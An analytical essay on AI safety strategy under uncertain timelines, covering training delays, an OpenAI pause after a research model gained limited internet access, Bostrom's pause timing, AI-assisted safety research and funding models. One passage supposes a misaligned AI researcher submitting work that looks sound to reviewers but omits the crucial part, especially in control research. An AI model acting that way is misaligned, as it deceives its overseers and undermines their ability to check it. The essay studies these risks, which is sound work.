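Suppose research goes twice as fast with the old model as with people alone, and 2.5 times as fast with the new one. If the company waits 14 days before using the new model, it does 28 days' worth of human research in that time instead of 35. Making up the missing 7 days' worth with the new model takes 2.8 days, which is the actual delay. Thirteen improvements of that size, each with the same wait, would add up to a delay of about 36 days.

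Waiting delays research more when each model is a bigger step forward. If the new model makes research five times as fast as the old one does, a 14-day wait delays research by about 11 days, and the delay can never exceed 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, counts the full 14 days for each of six generations of models, which gives 84 days, on the explicitly optimistic assumption that nobody makes any progress during the waits. This formula would usually give a lower figure.

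A delay also achieves nothing for the world as a whole if a rival at the same level carries on. If two companies would reach a dangerous capability in the same month and only one waits, the capability still arrives that month.

Delaying pretraining can gain more than 2 to 3 days, depending on which deadline the work has to meet. Some safeguards, such as filtering the training data, have to be ready before pretraining starts, so a team working on one of these gains the full six weeks. So does a security team that must protect the new model's weights from the day they exist.

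### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the controls now in place. Frontier training runs have no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test whether the containment holds. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

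The company has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. Staff must review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

The 11-day pause probably delayed dangerous capabilities very little. The new controls could be worth much more, since they cover every later training run. OpenAI might have been able to build them without pausing training, in which case the pause's only benefit was avoiding the risk of training during those 11 days. But a company that keeps training while it repairs its containment is relying on containment it knows is faulty.

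### What a delay is worth to a safety project

The table shows how a delay would change a safety project's chance of finishing before AI outperforms human experts at virtually all tasks. It uses the equal mix of forecasts from earlier, and assumes that probability is spread evenly between the forecast dates and that the delay is the same whichever forecast is right.

| Project started in January 2027 | No delay | 126-day delay | One-year delay |
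|---|---|---|---|
| One year long | 70% | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Two years long | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Four years long | 45% | 48% | 53% |

A short delay helps the one-year project most because this mix puts so much of the risk in 2027. Four extra months matter less to a project that was likely to finish well before or well after the deadline.

On Greenblatt's figures, 126 more days would lower the risk of takeover by about 2 percentage points at the average rate, or by about 6 if the early gains are larger. A delay of 2 to 3 days would lower it by a tenth of a point or less. A reduction of a tenth of a point would still be worthwhile if a company had to delay one training run by six weeks to get it, but it would not solve the problem.

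Delaying AI development can take time to arrange. A company can postpone a training run in a day, but a legal limit on every company needs a legislature and a way to check compliance. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. If a 60-day wait took a year to become law, as California's AI law did, it would begin in about January 2028. On the early view of the forecasts, AI has an even chance of outperforming human experts by then.

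### A year or two, or many years

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if companies spent that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers had little to study. Today's models can do both, and Amodei sees them as a rich source of evidence about how training goes right or wrong.

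Gould and Bostock point out that the measures Amodei proposes would not gain that much time. A 60-day wait with each new model gains about a third of a year. If the gain grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait almost six months with each model to gain one year. The 15 per cent cap on computing power comes closer to a year, but Larsen and Dean expect even a year to be too short to prevent a takeover, and would use it to set up a longer-lasting policy.

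Lifland thinks making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety. The American lead over China is far shorter, so Lifland thinks an international deal will probably be necessary. The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

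They disagree mainly about how fast safety work reduces risk. Suppose the risk starts at 40 per cent. If each year of work halves it, two years bring it down to 10 per cent. If each year cuts it by only a tenth, two years bring it down to about 32 per cent.

The time needed also depends on how low the risk has to go. Getting it down to 1 per cent would still take more than five years at the faster rate and about 35 at the slower rate. Someone could therefore accept Amodei's September claim that two years would greatly reduce the risk, and still agree with Lifland that making it very small takes much longer. In his November essay, Amodei goes further and says that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, which seems fair.

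Nobody has a good measurement of how quickly extra time lowers the risk, but the first year is worth gaining even at the slower rate, which lowers the risk from 40 to 36 per cent. The rate matters much more when choosing between a temporary limit on companies and an international agreement, which would take long and uncertain work.

How much time the United States can take without a deal is also in dispute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and poorer methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, adds that America's real advantage is its computing power for AI, about nine times China's, which it need not give up in a slowdown. That advantage depends on export controls that keep advanced chips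 out of China, and it matters less if China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep dividing theirs.

### Bostrom's case for pausing later

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that developers should often move quickly until they have a very capable system and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

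Bostrom's argument is based only on the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most deaths from disease and ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because nobody's body would age past 20. If x is the chance that building it kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

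When waiting can make the launch safer, the best date depends on how fast the risk falls. A life expectancy of 40 years means a yearly death rate of about 2.5 per cent, so another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than that. The table applies this rule to a launch that has a 20 per cent chance of disaster today. It counts only a person's chance of living to see a successful launch, because the years before the launch are few compared with the 1,400 expected after it.

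| Share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes | Best time to launch | Chance of living to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Now | 80% |
| 20% | In 3 years | 83% |
| 90% | In about a year | 96% |

In Bostrom's fuller models, the optimal delay is also longest when safety progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast.

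The case for pausing late also assumes that safety progress speeds up sharply once the system exists. Until then, researchers must work on weaker systems without knowing how the real one will be built. Afterwards they can run it under restrictions, look for failures and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom supposes that progress is very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, back to the rate before the system existed for several years, and then very slow. Under these assumptions, a year of delay after the system exists gains much more safety than a year of delay before it. In some of these scenarios, speeding up development is best because the period of rapid progress then starts sooner.

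Bostrom also considers a launch date that depends on safety tests, where a system with risk r fails each test with probability r. If the risk stayed the same between tests, a system with an 80 per cent risk would pass three tests less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a system with a 20 per cent risk and 73 per cent for one with a 10 per cent risk. Such tests would catch most very risky systems but do little to distinguish a fairly risky system from a safer one.

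The argument depends on three things that a planner might reject. It leaves out future generations, and Bostrom notes that earlier work counting them found that very long delays could be best. It requires a company to stop just when its system is most valuable and its rivals are probably close behind. It also assumes that researchers can study the system safely, but loss of control could begin while a company is still using a system internally. Bostrom accepts that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

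Amodei and Bostrom both expect researchers to learn fastest from systems that already exist. They disagree about whether today's models are similar enough to future dangerous ones for the lessons to apply. If today's models are similar enough, a delay now is worth about as much as one later, and companies are more likely to manage it because less is at stake.

### Handing unfinished research to AI

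Unfinished work may be worth more than it used to be if AI can take it over. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 essay, defends research that people could not finish for decades, such as the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent should reason. A future AI researcher can use even a partial theory to decide which questions to pursue. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what matters.

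AI already does a good deal of research at the leading companies. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents had completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

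These figures show that AI can do many short, well-defined tasks. They are weaker evidence that it can continue developing a theory its human authors only partly understand.

Starting early may also save little labour. Suppose a safety project needs four years of human work, and from January 2028 AI makes such work five times as fast. A team that starts in January 2027 has three years of work left when the AI arrives, and finishes about 7 months later. A team that waits for the AI has all four years of work left, and finishes in just under 10 months. The first team's extra year of human work brings the result forward by about 10 weeks.

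Early work is worth far more if it improves the choice of direction. If AI left to itself would pursue a workable approach 30 per cent of the time, and a year of human groundwork raised this to 50 per cent, that year would be worthwhile even if it saved no labour. One reader objected in reply to the essay that groundwork could do harm if it pointed the wrong way, because AI might then build rapidly on a bad idea. The same reader thought that short timelines cut the value of long-term research by a factor of about ten.

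A half-finished project is therefore most useful to an AI that takes it over if it contains a clear statement of the problem, a record of what failed and why, and a way to recognise a correct answer. Engineering that AI will soon do easily can wait, unless people need the result before then.

### The same labour speeds up capabilities

Faster safety research doesn't help a team that is behind if capabilities research speeds up by the same factor. Suppose safety researchers need three more years to finish their work and capabilities researchers need two to build a dangerous system. If AI makes both groups five times as fast, the safety work takes about 7 months and the dangerous system arrives in about 5. The safety team is still late, and there is less time to pass a law or persuade anyone to stop.

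AI labour therefore helps only if safety research gets a larger share of it or makes better use of it. Larsen and Dean give an example of how large a shift might be possible, in which a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing power and raises other research, including safety, from 4 to 11 per cent. The ratio of capabilities research to other research falls from 16 to 1 to less than 2 to 1.

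*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare two sources of extra computing power for safety research. A company can take it from capabilities research, which also gives safety researchers more time, or from customers, which does not delay AI development. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if it starts lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slows capabilities research.

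This is encouraging for anyone who cannot get a delay, but the result depends on the assumption that computing power reliably produces safety knowledge. If safety research lacks good ideas or trustworthy checks more than it lacks chips, moving chips will achieve less, and extra time may be worth more than Gan's figures imply.

Waiting periods can also favour safety research. Anthropic's 14-day rule stops staff from using a new model to improve capabilities but lets them use it for safety work, so only safety researchers have the better assistant during that time. The gain is modest, and smaller when a safety result also improves capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant.

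In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), the preferred policy combines a cap on computing power with a rule that only older models may do capabilities research. The cap slows progress immediately, while the rule has more effect in the long run.

### Safety results are harder to check

A capabilities researcher can usually tell whether an idea worked by comparing scores on a standard test, but a safety researcher may need to know how a system will behave when it is more capable than any system tested so far, or when it believes nobody is watching. Asking the system is not enough. The model that Baines and colleagues trained kept describing its rules correctly after it had mostly stopped following them.

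Slow checking limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a capabilities project and a safety project would each take people a year, and AI does everything except the checking ten times as fast. If checking takes up 10 per cent of that year for the capabilities project and 40 per cent for the safety project, the capabilities project now takes 2.3 months and the safety project takes 5.5, so the safety work finishes more than three months later.

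Poor checking also lets mistakes through. Suppose AI produces 100 safety proposals, of which 10 are sound. If reviewers accept 90 per cent of the sound proposals and 20 per cent of the flawed ones, they accept 27, of which only 9 are sound. Doubling the number of proposals would not change that proportion. If reviewers accepted only 5 per cent of the flawed ones, about two-thirds of the proposals they accepted would be sound.

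This assumes that the mistakes are honest. A misaligned AI researcher might produce work that looked good to reviewers but left out the part that mattered, and it would have the most reason to do so in research on controlling systems like itself. People who want to use AI for safety research therefore have to solve part of the problem before they can trust its help with the rest.

The objection is weaker for work with a clear test, such as finding software flaws, writing monitoring code or searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. Reviewers can confirm these results by running them. Teams can also measure how good their checking is by planting known flaws in the AI's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. They can start with today's models, before they depend on the AI's work.

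## Ranking interventions and dividing effort when the deadline is uncertain

Some safety measures are almost worthless if they arrive a year late, while others keep most of their value. The table ranks nine AI interventions by how much value they would keep if they took effect a year after the deadline, starting with those that would lose the most. The deadline is the day a dangerous model first comes into use, assumed here to be one, three or ten years after January 2027. D marks figures based on data, and J marks judgements.

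| Intervention | Time needed | Retrofit possible? | Start by, for January 2028 | For January 2030 | For January 2037 | Value left if a year late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights and training secrets | 6 months (J) | No | July 2027 | July 2029 | July 2036 | 10%: protects later models (J) |
| Training a student, plus a first year's work | 36 months (J) | Does not apply | January 2025 | January 2027 | January 2034 | 20%: skills, if people still do the research (J) |
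| Monitoring a company's own AI agents | 3 months (J) | Yes, but not for past actions | October 2027 | October 2029 | October 2036 | 30%: covers later work (J) |
| Filtering training data, including the training run | 9 months (J) | Only by training again | April 2027 | April 2029 | April 2036 | 30%: helps the next model (J) |
| Filtering requests to a hosted model | 1 month (J) | Yes | December 2027 | December 2029 | December 2036 | 40%: stops attackers who never switch to open models (J) |
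| Disclosure law like California's | 12 months (D) | Partly | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2036 | 60%: covers later models (J) |
| European technical standard | 41 months (D) | Partly | August 2024 | August 2026 | August 2033 | 60%: covers later products (J) |
| International inspection | 8 years (D, one case) | Yes, if governments admit inspectors | January 2020 | January 2022 | January 2029 | 60%: covers later models (J) |
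| Rebuilding hospital networks | 24 months (J) | Yes | January 2026 | January 2028 | January 2035 | 80%: stops later attacks (J) |

The 60 per cent figures are based on the assumptions that a rule would be useful for ten years and that there is a 30 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster in the year it is missing. The hospital figure is based on the assumption that attacks continue at a steady rate for five years. A reader who disagrees with these guesses can change them without affecting the dates, which are the deadline minus the time needed.

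If the deadline is January 2028, it is already too late to start four of the nine interventions, and work on a disclosure law would have to begin next month. If the deadline is January 2030, it is too late for only two, the standard and the inspections. If it is 2037, all nine are still possible.

Waiting does the most harm when the deadline is likely to fall during the wait. Under the equal mix of forecasts used earlier, delaying the six-month security project from January 2027 to January 2028 raises its chance of being late from 15 to 35 per cent. If a late project keeps a tenth of its value, the delay reduces the project's expected value by about a fifth. The 41-month standard has about an even chance of being late even if work starts now, and another year adds only about 5 points to that chance. The standard is therefore less urgent than the security project, though its high chance of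 being late also means it is worth less than its supporters may assume.

### Ord's case for waiting and for starting early

Urgent work can address the wrong problem. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this in a 2014 essay on existential risk (which includes the risk of human extinction) for the Global Priorities Project. Someone who spends ten years making AI safer may find that another danger mattered more, that policy would have done more good than research, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness. People know less about the form a threat will take when it is further away, so an hour of work on it is usually worth more later.

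Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. Skills and good management help in every later year, and growth compounds, so an early hour spent recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has stages that people must finish in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure how much this ordering mattered, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

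Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. He also thought it quite plausible that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much in 2014 as it would be later. If both guesses were right, an hour of recruiting was worth at least 100 hours of research. Ord still saw reasons to do some research early, because it could show whether a risk was real, earn academic respect and attract donors.

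The multiplier for growth depends on how many years are left. At the 25 per cent yearly growth assumed earlier, a field becomes about nine times as large in ten years but only about twice as large in three. In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040. With a 2030 deadline, the same reasoning gives much more weight to direct work.

### How the early work turned out

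The best-known success of early AI safety research is training from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI published their first results in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. OpenAI later reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano recalls aiming to finish a version of the work for language models in the first half of 2018, and says the schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic. Adding 50% to the estimate, the test suggested earlier for plans without a track record, would not have allowed enough time.

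Human feedback also made AI more attractive to customers. *What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues that this work led to ChatGPT, whose launch brought many billions of dollars into AI development. Christiano thinks that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. He guesses that his own work on human feedback and early language models at OpenAI made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner. People's preference for the much smaller model suggests that human feedback mattered more commercially than Christiano thinks, though it does not show how much of the gap another method could have closed. Christiano also expected somebody to develop the method eventually, in which case starting early mainly made its benefits and harms arrive sooner.

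Theoretical research has achieved less. From 2013, MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the theory of ideal agents. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) judged that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and turned to informing policymakers and the public. One MIRI employee still considers the theory a clear success for its time, because many of its ideas have become basic to discussions of agency. But unlike the work on human feedback, it has not given developers a widely used training method.

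Efforts to grow the field succeeded, at least in numbers. According to the estimate given earlier, about 1,100 people were working full-time on AI safety by 2025. Ord writes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance about ten years ago, and that it now has hundreds of practitioners. Direct research also helped the field grow. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, other AI researchers became interested in alignment because its methods were useful for language models, not because they were curious or worried about extinction.

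The record supports Ord on growth but only partly on research. A tenfold discount looks far too harsh for work on human feedback, which researchers could test on the systems they had, but it may be about right for theory about systems that nobody could yet build. These are only two lines of research, and both are famous, so they may not be typical.

Ord's estimates also leave out work that does harm. If a growing field sends many of its people to companies that are speeding up AI, as *What just happened?* describes, growth multiplies the harm too. Ord's advice to spend a decade mainly on growth and direction before shifting towards specific risks has also aged badly, since on the early forecasts it would have left only a few years for direct work. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) judges that newer models are better aligned than older ones, but not by enough to match the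 higher stakes. More direct work before 2024 might have narrowed that gap.

### Cook and Corlouer's model of spending

A funder has to decide how much money to spend now and how much to keep. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. The funder's money earns a return until it goes on research or on influence over AI developers. With their best guesses filled in, three equations describe how the funder's position changes:

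dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

M is money and r is its rate of return. R and I are the stocks of research and influence, and x and y are yearly spending on each. c is the amount of influence a dollar buys, which falls as more people compete for influence.

The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns. Doubling a year's research spending produces 1.23 times as much new research, so spreading a sum evenly over two years produces about 62 per cent more research than spending it all in one. The last term in the second and third equations makes each stock decay. Influence halves in about 2.8 years, for example because the companies a funder has influence over fall behind others, while research takes about 23 years to halve. After ten years without further spending, 74 per cent of the research but only 8 per cent of the influence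 would still be useful.

The model combines the two stocks into a measure of preparedness. The chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows, and the funder weights that chance by the probability of AGI arriving in each year. Unspent money improves safety only if a late warning gives the funder time to spend it. In one version, the funder learns six months ahead that AGI is coming and manages to spend 10 per cent of the money, which makes success 36 per cent more likely than with no warning. If the funder has a year's warning and spends 20 per cent, success is 56 per cent more likely.

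Cook and Corlouer recommended that funders spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and up to 35 per cent if AGI was likely by 2030 and hard to make safe. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 per cent. With a median AGI date of 2040, the best rate over the 2020s was roughly 8 to 18 per cent. When Cook later allowed nearly all the inputs to vary at once, the best constant rate was 4 to 6 per cent.

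Many of the inputs are out of date. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion as committed to effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety funding. More than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the following month. They expected the money to grow by 20 per cent a year at first, and took their middle forecast for AGI from a public forecasting site whose median was then 2040. They also assumed that spending cannot delay AGI, which is harder to accept now that companies are postponing training runs.

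Readers also pointed out that the model has only one funder, so it cannot show how several funders would react to each other's spending. They added that good projects might run out and that spending too freely could damage the funders' reputation. One reader found that the value of spending after a late warning depended on whether the model counted money in dollars or millions of dollars, which is an error. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending, so the error did not affect them. That is a fair defence of the 5 to 35 per cent range, but not of the figures for late warnings.

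The direction of the advice is more reliable than the percentages. Suppose a funder has £100 million growing at 8.5 per cent a year, and AGI arrives in May 2030, the median date on the equal mix. Spending 5 per cent a year would leave about £111 million, and spending 35 per cent would leave about £31 million. Cook has since guessed that money will probably be of little use after superintelligence, which is a reason to give faster. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a separate model in which leftover money does have value, and faster spending is still better when AGI is closer. But the funder in that model makes only one decision per decade, so it can't be used to plan spending over the next three years.

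Small changes in a forecast matter little to the spending plan. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared a forecast with a median of 2027 to one with a median of 2039. A funder who went from being nearly certain of the later forecast to being nearly certain of the earlier one gained up to 40 per cent by changing plans, and a funder who switched the other way gained 20 per cent. A funder whose confidence in either forecast rose from 40 to 60 per cent gained very little.

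### Whether to plan for an early or a late deadline

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares how much good a person could do in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each world is. If the deadline is close, fewer people will have time to help and the danger is greater. The paper argues that these reasons for putting all effort into that case cover only half of the comparison.

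Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Two researchers, named only as Mia and Will, estimated the chance of a very good future in each world if AI does not take over. Mia's estimate for 2027 was 21 per cent, the product of the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power (76 per cent), avoiding other catastrophes (97 per cent), those in charge having good enough values (57 per cent), and avoiding later failures of judgement or cooperation (50 per cent).

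| Automated AI research by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both estimates are highest for 2035, when society has more time to prepare than in 2027 and authoritarian governments have less control over AI than in 2045. To do as much good in the 2027 world as in the 2035 one, someone would have to reduce takeover risk by 29 per cent more on Mia's figures and 54 per cent more on Will's.

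Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well pass that test. Suppose a researcher could lower the risk by 0.02 percentage points in the 2027 world or 0.01 in the 2035 world. The 2027 work is worth more, because twice the reduction outweighs the 2035 work's advantage of 29 or 54 per cent. Funders are in a different position, because new projects need time to hire people and may be unable to spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. If a funder's money could achieve only half as much by 2027 as by 2035, the 2035 work would be worth 2.6 times as much on Mia's figures. The funder should then favour the 2027 work only if the 2027 world is more than 2.6 times as likely as the 2035 world.

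Mia and Will describe several of their numbers as "illegible guesses" and say that estimates made on another day could easily have put the short deadline first. The difference between researchers and funders is better supported, because it depends mainly on how quickly people can put money to use. That difference doesn't justify funders ignoring 2027, since they can spend some money within a year on retraining engineers and on security work.

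Ord now gives a simpler defence of slow projects, which is that they will probably have an effect in time. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for AI that transforms society, with an 80 per cent range from 3 to 100 years away. A book that takes five years to have an effect then has a one-in-five chance of being too late, so it keeps 80 per cent of its expected value. On the equal mix used here, it would keep a little over 40 per cent. In July, Ord still thought AI that transforms society was likely a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026).

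In one reply to *Broad Timelines*, a commenter accepts that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still plan for early deadlines. The commenter gives a 50 per cent chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years. They also argue that work aimed at an early deadline usually stays useful if the deadline is late, while work aimed at a late deadline is less likely to be useful if the deadline is early. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* finds an exception in education. A master's degree is still useful if AI arrives late, whereas researchers aiming at a late deadline have to guess what AI development will look like by then. People preparing for a late deadline should therefore generally build skills and institutions before making detailed technical plans, much as Ord advised in 2014.

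### An example with three deadlines

Suppose a funder can spend one budget on monitoring AI agents, campaigning for a law or training students. The funder sees a 30 per cent chance that the deadline is one year away, a 30 per cent chance that it is three years away and a 40 per cent chance that it is ten years away. The units measure harm avoided, and all the values are invented.

Monitoring takes three months, so it meets every deadline, but methods built for today's models become less useful as models change. The law takes two years and is worth 12 units if on time and 2 if late. The students also need two years, then produce 2.5 units a year until the deadline.

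| Intervention | Deadline in 1 year | In 3 years | In 10 years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Law | 2 | 12 | 12 | 9.0 |
| Training | 0 | 2.5 | 20 | 8.8 |

The expected value of an intervention is the sum of its values under each possible deadline, each multiplied by the chance of that deadline. For the law, this is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.4 × 12 = 9.0.

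Different probabilities can put any of the three first.

| Chances of 1, 3 and 10 years | Monitoring | Law | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 6.6 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 4.7 | 11.0 | 14.5 |

The ranking is just as sensitive to how long the law takes. If it takes four years instead of two, it misses the three-year deadline and its expected value falls from 9.0 to 6.0, which moves it from first place to last. A 10 per cent chance of that overrun is enough to put training ahead. California's law needed a second bill after the governor vetoed the first, so a planner should expect a higher chance than that.

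A small advantage in the ranking is a poor reason to spend the whole budget on one intervention. Suppose each intervention has the diminishing returns that Cook and Corlouer assumed for research, so that its value is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.3. With the original probabilities, the best division gives 38 per cent of the budget to the law, 37 per cent to training and 25 per cent to monitoring. This division is worth 17.6 units, almost twice as much as spending everything on the law, while an equal split among the three is worth 17.5.

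Dividing the budget also protects the funder against a bad forecast. If the true chances are 60, 25 and 15 per cent, the original division yields 12.7 units, about 4 per cent less than the best possible 13.3, while putting everything into the law yields 6.

These results hold only if small projects have some value. If a third of the money is too little to get a law passed, the funder should either pay for the whole campaign or leave it to someone else. Money held back for a late warning should go only to work that people can finish in the time left. With six months' warning, for example, the funder could pay for monitoring but not for a two-year campaign.

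People's effort is harder to allocate than money, because each person can start some kinds of work much sooner than others. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests that staff at leading AI companies should concentrate on early deadlines and school pupils on late ones, even if both groups agree on how likely each deadline is.
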